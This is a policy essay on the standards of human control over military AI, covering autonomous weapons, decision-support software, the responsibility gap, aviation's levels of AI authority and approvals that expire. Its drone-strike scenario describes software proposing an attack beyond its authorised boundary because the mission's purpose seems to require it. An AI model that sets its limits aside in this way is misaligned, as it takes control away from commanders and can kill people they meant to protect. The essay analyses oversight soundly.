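"Meaningful human control" keeps a person close enough to a system to stop it. The campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013, and the ICRC argues for "meaningful human control and judgement" over decisions that endanger people in war. Governments have never agreed on a definition. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, describe it as a supervisory relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene in what it does. They report four elements that recur in existing definitions:

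- The operator has the training and information to make an informed decision.
- The operator has a working way to intervene, and enough time to use it.
- Testing has shown the system to be predictable and reliable.
- Someone is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

The best argument for this standard is that it ties responsibility to a real ability to prevent harm. The main objection is that the standard depends on a link between the person and the machine. An enemy can jam the link, and waiting for a person gives up much of the speed that made the machine attractive. This objection, which Hepworth and colleagues argue forcefully, applies mostly to a strict reading of the standard. Their own definition does not require the operator to steer the machine continuously.

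DoD's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from 2012, and the US government has defended it ever since. Its best argument is that no single level suits every weapon. A ship's gun has seconds to hit an incoming missile, while there is usually time to review a strike on a building. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, US officials added that judgment does not require manual control, only human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

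The main objection is that "appropriate" sets no minimum. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. But it does require senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

Allied wording falls between these two standards. The Cove reports that British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight", while related doctrine describes meaningful human control as achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". A country's choice of phrase therefore indicates less about its practice than the diplomatic argument over wording suggests.

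"Meaningful human command", a term the researcher Kate Devitt introduced in 2023, treats the machine more like a junior officer. Under mission command, which most Western armies say they follow, a commander sets the purpose, desired result and limits, and subordinates choose the means. Devitt proposed "advance control directives", modelled on the instructions patients leave for doctors in case they can no longer speak for themselves. Hepworth and colleagues would delegate more broadly. Their machine receives the commander's intent, works out how to achieve it within limits that testers have certified, and may pass parts of the job to other machines.

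The strongest argument for it is that it still works when communications fail and fits how armies already assign authority. The main objection is that an officer's initiative depends on shared experience and an understanding of why the orders exist, and that an officer who abuses it can face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust cannot apply to a machine, and replace it with the commander's one-way confidence in a tested system. They want to shape the machine's choices through constraints and preferences because they do not expect to predict every action. The certificate's value therefore depends on evidence that those constraints will hold, and such evidence is scarce for language-model agents.

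### When the link to headquarters fails

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their standard with a fictional evacuation. A commander under fire puts an unconscious soldier in a robotic vehicle and chooses one of the three routes it offers. The commander orders the vehicle to favour concealment over speed, and to notify them with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the travel time. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the best detour adds 7%. The vehicle's report does not get through, so it takes the detour at once. The commander receives the report during the detour and approves.

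Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative one would want from a human subordinate. But it is an easy case. On a one-hour journey, the detour exceeds the limit by 72 seconds, it harms nobody, and the commander happens to agree with it. The order also did not specify what to do if no reply came.

A strike is a harder case. Suppose a drone team has approval to destroy a missile launcher inside a marked area. Jamming cuts the team off from headquarters, and the launcher drives away. The team's planning software proposes following it and attacking 3 km beyond the boundary. The table shows what each standard would require if the lieutenant leading the team can still control the drones, and if jamming has cut that link too.

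| Standard | Lieutenant still controls the drones | Drones are on their own |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | The lieutenant may approve only with enough information and time to check the target, and a way to abort | No strike |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The lieutenant must be able to exercise judgment, but no rule fixes how much checking is enough | Drones that cannot finish the attack within the intended area must break it off or get an operator's input |
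| Meaningful human command | The lieutenant may approve if headquarters delegated attacks beyond the boundary | The drones may strike if their orders and certified limits cover it |

The first two standards determine whether a person decides, but not whether that person has permission to do so. Headquarters may have drawn the boundary because a friendly patrol was on the other side, and neither the lieutenant nor the software would know this. A lieutenant who checked the video carefully could satisfy meaningful human control and still kill members of the patrol. The lieutenant's authority to cross the boundary must come from orders and the rules of engagement.

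Human command deals with authority more directly, but the reasoning in the evacuation story becomes dangerous here. If the commander's intent is to stop the launcher from firing, a machine could use that intent to justify crossing almost any boundary. A limit doesn't constrain the machine if the machine may set it aside whenever the purpose seems to require it. Richard and colleagues warn of a similar problem in a system that reorders priorities on its own, where the software ends up with decision rights because nobody deliberately assigned them.

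A commander could reduce this risk by marking which limits are absolute and stating what the system may do when it gets no reply. The evacuation order might allow a detour of up to 15% if no reply arrives within a minute, and the strike order might forbid any attack outside the area without a reply. The launcher would then sometimes escape and fire, but the commander would have chosen to accept that in advance, based on information about the area that the drones lacked.

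### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose a weapon that chooses its own targets destroys an ambulance. The argument runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they chose it, or could have foreseen and prevented it.
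2. The operator could not foresee that the weapon would attack this ambulance.
3. The designers did not decide to attack it, and may even have warned that the weapon makes mistakes.
4. The machine cannot answer for what it did, because punishment means nothing to it.
5. Nobody else is left to blame.

The conclusion is that nobody is responsible for a death that somebody ought to answer for.

The second premise is the weakest, because foreseeing the type of error can be enough. If a commander knows that a weapon mistakes one ambulance in 50 for a military lorry, and sends it into a town with 100 ambulances, the commander can expect about two such mistakes without knowing which ambulances will be involved. The fifth premise is also doubtful. Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of people always decides to build, approve and deploy a system, so human decisions never disappear. But each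 person in the chain may have made a small, excusable mistake, and in that case blame is still hard to assign.

The ICRC holds that individuals and their commanders are responsible for legal judgments and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. However, the legal doctrine of command responsibility is of limited use here. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. Someone under their command must first have committed a crime, and software cannot form criminal intent. Prosecutors would therefore have to charge the commander directly for the decision to use the weapon, which is difficult if the commander was merely careless. The state can still owe reparation for an unlawful attack by its forces, even if no individual is guilty.

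Under product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if no one meant harm. EU rules that take effect on 9 December 2026 explicitly treat software as a product. Product liability could matter for civilian air traffic systems, but it is a weak remedy in war. After the *Vincennes* shootdown, relatives of the dead sued the US government and the companies behind the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because US law bars such claims when they arise from combat.

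The responsibility gap looks smaller for decision support because a person approves each strike. But that person may then be blamed for an error they had no realistic way to spot. The ICRC acknowledges that the way these systems work may make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible. It would be fairer to look first at the people who knew the error rate and set the number of targets each officer had to review.

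### Which rules cover decision support

DoD Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets on its own after activation. The directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so software such as Maven does not need the senior review that an autonomous weapon does. The law of armed conflict still applies to every attack the software helps to plan.

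CSIS, a Washington think tank, explains in *Defining Autonomy* that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no new version appears to be public. Outside experts differ on how much to change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants the existing definitions tightened. CSIS wants them to also cover the software that directs weapons, arguing that this software increasingly determines what to strike.

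The think tank's proposal is meant to cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a death, but its proposed definition still applies only to agents that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The definition would exclude Maven as long as an officer had to click, however little the officer checked. To cover decision support, the rule would have to depend on what the software contributes to a strike, such as naming the target.

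Military doctrine is meanwhile moving towards less human involvement. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 but did not publish. The doctrine envisages a shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Today an officer must approve, but after such a shift a person would have at most a veto. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for ethical guidelines, but includes none. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may be consistent with the doctrine, which describes a possible future.

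Congress could extend the American standard to planning software. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The bill does not explain what that judgment would involve, which is also the directive's main weakness.

Commanders have a legal duty to weigh the available information. The ICRC accepts that software can help them do this, but urges particular caution with tools that recommend actions or make predictions. A commander who relies on one system's output alone to judge whether a target is lawful is unlikely to have met that duty. The ICRC wants users to be able to challenge an output and check it against another source. It also notes that armed forces already recognise slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties. Governments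 are bound by the duties behind these recommendations, but not by the recommendations themselves.

The UN's main talks concern autonomous weapons and cover decision support only indirectly. Hepworth and colleagues report that the expert group now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines rival terms. In September 2025, 42 states declared the group's draft text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. A December 2024 General Assembly resolution addressed military AI more broadly but created no binding rules.

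The understanding reported after Presidents Trump and Xi met in 2026 is wider. According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. On its face, this includes decision support, but "involved" could mean anything from investigating a target to clicking on it. China's account was that AI should always remain under human control. Neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks, so neither can show that the other has broken it.

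### How aviation divides authority

In civil aviation, regulators approve the equipment and license the people who use it. Under EU rules from 2023, equipment that controllers use to keep aircraft apart needs a certificate from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and lighter procedures apply to less critical equipment. National authorities license controllers, whose permission to work at a particular unit lapses after at most three years unless they show continued competence. After an accident, investigators can therefore ask separately whether the equipment met its certificate and whether the controller was qualified to use it.

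The contrast with the military is weaker in the United States, where the FAA both regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. A separate FAA office oversees the agency's air traffic services, but SMART is still the agency's own tool.

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA sorts AI into six levels by how authority is divided between people and software. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What the software does | Example |
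|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person perceive or understand | Highlights two aircraft on converging paths |
| 1B | Helps a person choose | Suggests a turn for the controller to accept or reject |
| 2A | Carries out assigned tasks under the person's full authority | Sends routine handover messages while the controller watches |
| 2B | Shares a goal with the person and reallocates tasks as conditions change | Agrees with the controller which conflicts each will handle |
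| 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | Runs a quiet sector and alerts a controller to problems |
| 3B | Decides and acts without the possibility of override | Runs a sector that nobody can take over |

SMART, as the FAA describes it, would be at level 1B. An agent like Mallard would be at level 3A if it controlled a live sector under supervision. The evidence a developer must provide depends on both the level and how dangerous a failure would be, so a tool that only makes suggestions may still need strong evidence if a bad suggestion could cause a collision.

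In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI. They cover only levels 1 and 2, and rules for particular parts of aviation are to follow. EASA's guidance also assumes that developers freeze a model before approval. An agent whose stored memories change its behaviour in service does not easily fit that assumption, even if it has little authority.

The FAA has not adopted a comparable scale. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety relies on existing aviation requirements and distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which continue to change in use. The agency planned to start with learned systems and gain experience in lower-risk uses. This order is sensible, but it leaves the most adaptable systems, which military advocates most want, until last.

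### Approvals that expire

Richard and colleagues propose expiry dates and named owners of the remaining uncertainty, but leave most of the details open. An approval for the army's supply-route planner, for example, might let one brigade use one version for six months, in a region with current maps, with an officer checking each route. It would lapse early if somebody connected a new database or if monitoring showed that the routes had changed by more than an agreed amount. A senior officer would sign a statement of what remained unknown, such as how the planner would handle falsified maps.

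A fixed date would force another review of an agent that had changed through its memory, even if nobody had declared a change. The signature would also narrow the responsibility gap, because one identifiable person with the authority to refuse a stated risk would have accepted it before any harm occurred.

However, an expiry date alone is a slow safeguard. If harmful changes are equally likely to begin at any point in a 180-day approval, and only the renewal review would find them, they will continue for 90 days on average. A weekly check that reliably caught them would cut the average to three and a half days, but such checks need an agreed threshold for retesting, which does not yet exist.

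Some changes to an approved system need not require full reapproval. Richard and colleagues point to US medical-device regulation, under which a manufacturer can agree a limited range of future modifications with the regulator in advance. A military approval could similarly permit map updates but require new tests before anyone added an agent that proposed strikes. This would spare testers some work, provided the permitted changes did not combine in ways they had not examined.

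Ownership becomes harder to define when allies connect their systems. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a country joins a coalition's network of agents and brings its own rules of engagement and chain of authorisation. This immediately makes the certified list of components out of date, along with the boundary that determined what each country answered for. An owner who signed for the original system cannot reasonably answer for the enlarged one. The coalition would have to name a new owner or restrict the newcomer's agents until it did.

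Approvals that expire can also make it easier to field equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 order to deliver anti-drone equipment faster. When tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer documentation is completed. The order also names owners, but their job is to remove obstacles to approval. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk.

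This may be reasonable for equipment that troops need urgently, since delay can also kill people. But if officials must sign an explanation for a refusal and not for an approval, they have a reason to approve. The rule against repeated reviews would also leave unnoticed changes in an agentic system unreviewed. A safer arrangement would require a signature for both approvals and refusals, and new evidence at each renewal.

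An expiry date would be hardest to enforce when an approval ran out in the middle of a campaign. Commanders would press for an extension, particularly if they no longer had the staff to do the work by hand, and the owner might have little new evidence to justify refusing. Repeated extensions would make the expiry date a formality. The owner could refuse only if the force had kept a working fallback, such as an older version of the software or enough trained planners.

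Expiry dates on software would also not fix outdated data. Renewing Maven's approval, for example, would not have corrected the old database entry for the school in Minab. An expiry date on the entry itself, after which nobody could use it for targeting without checking a recent image, would have addressed that error more directly.
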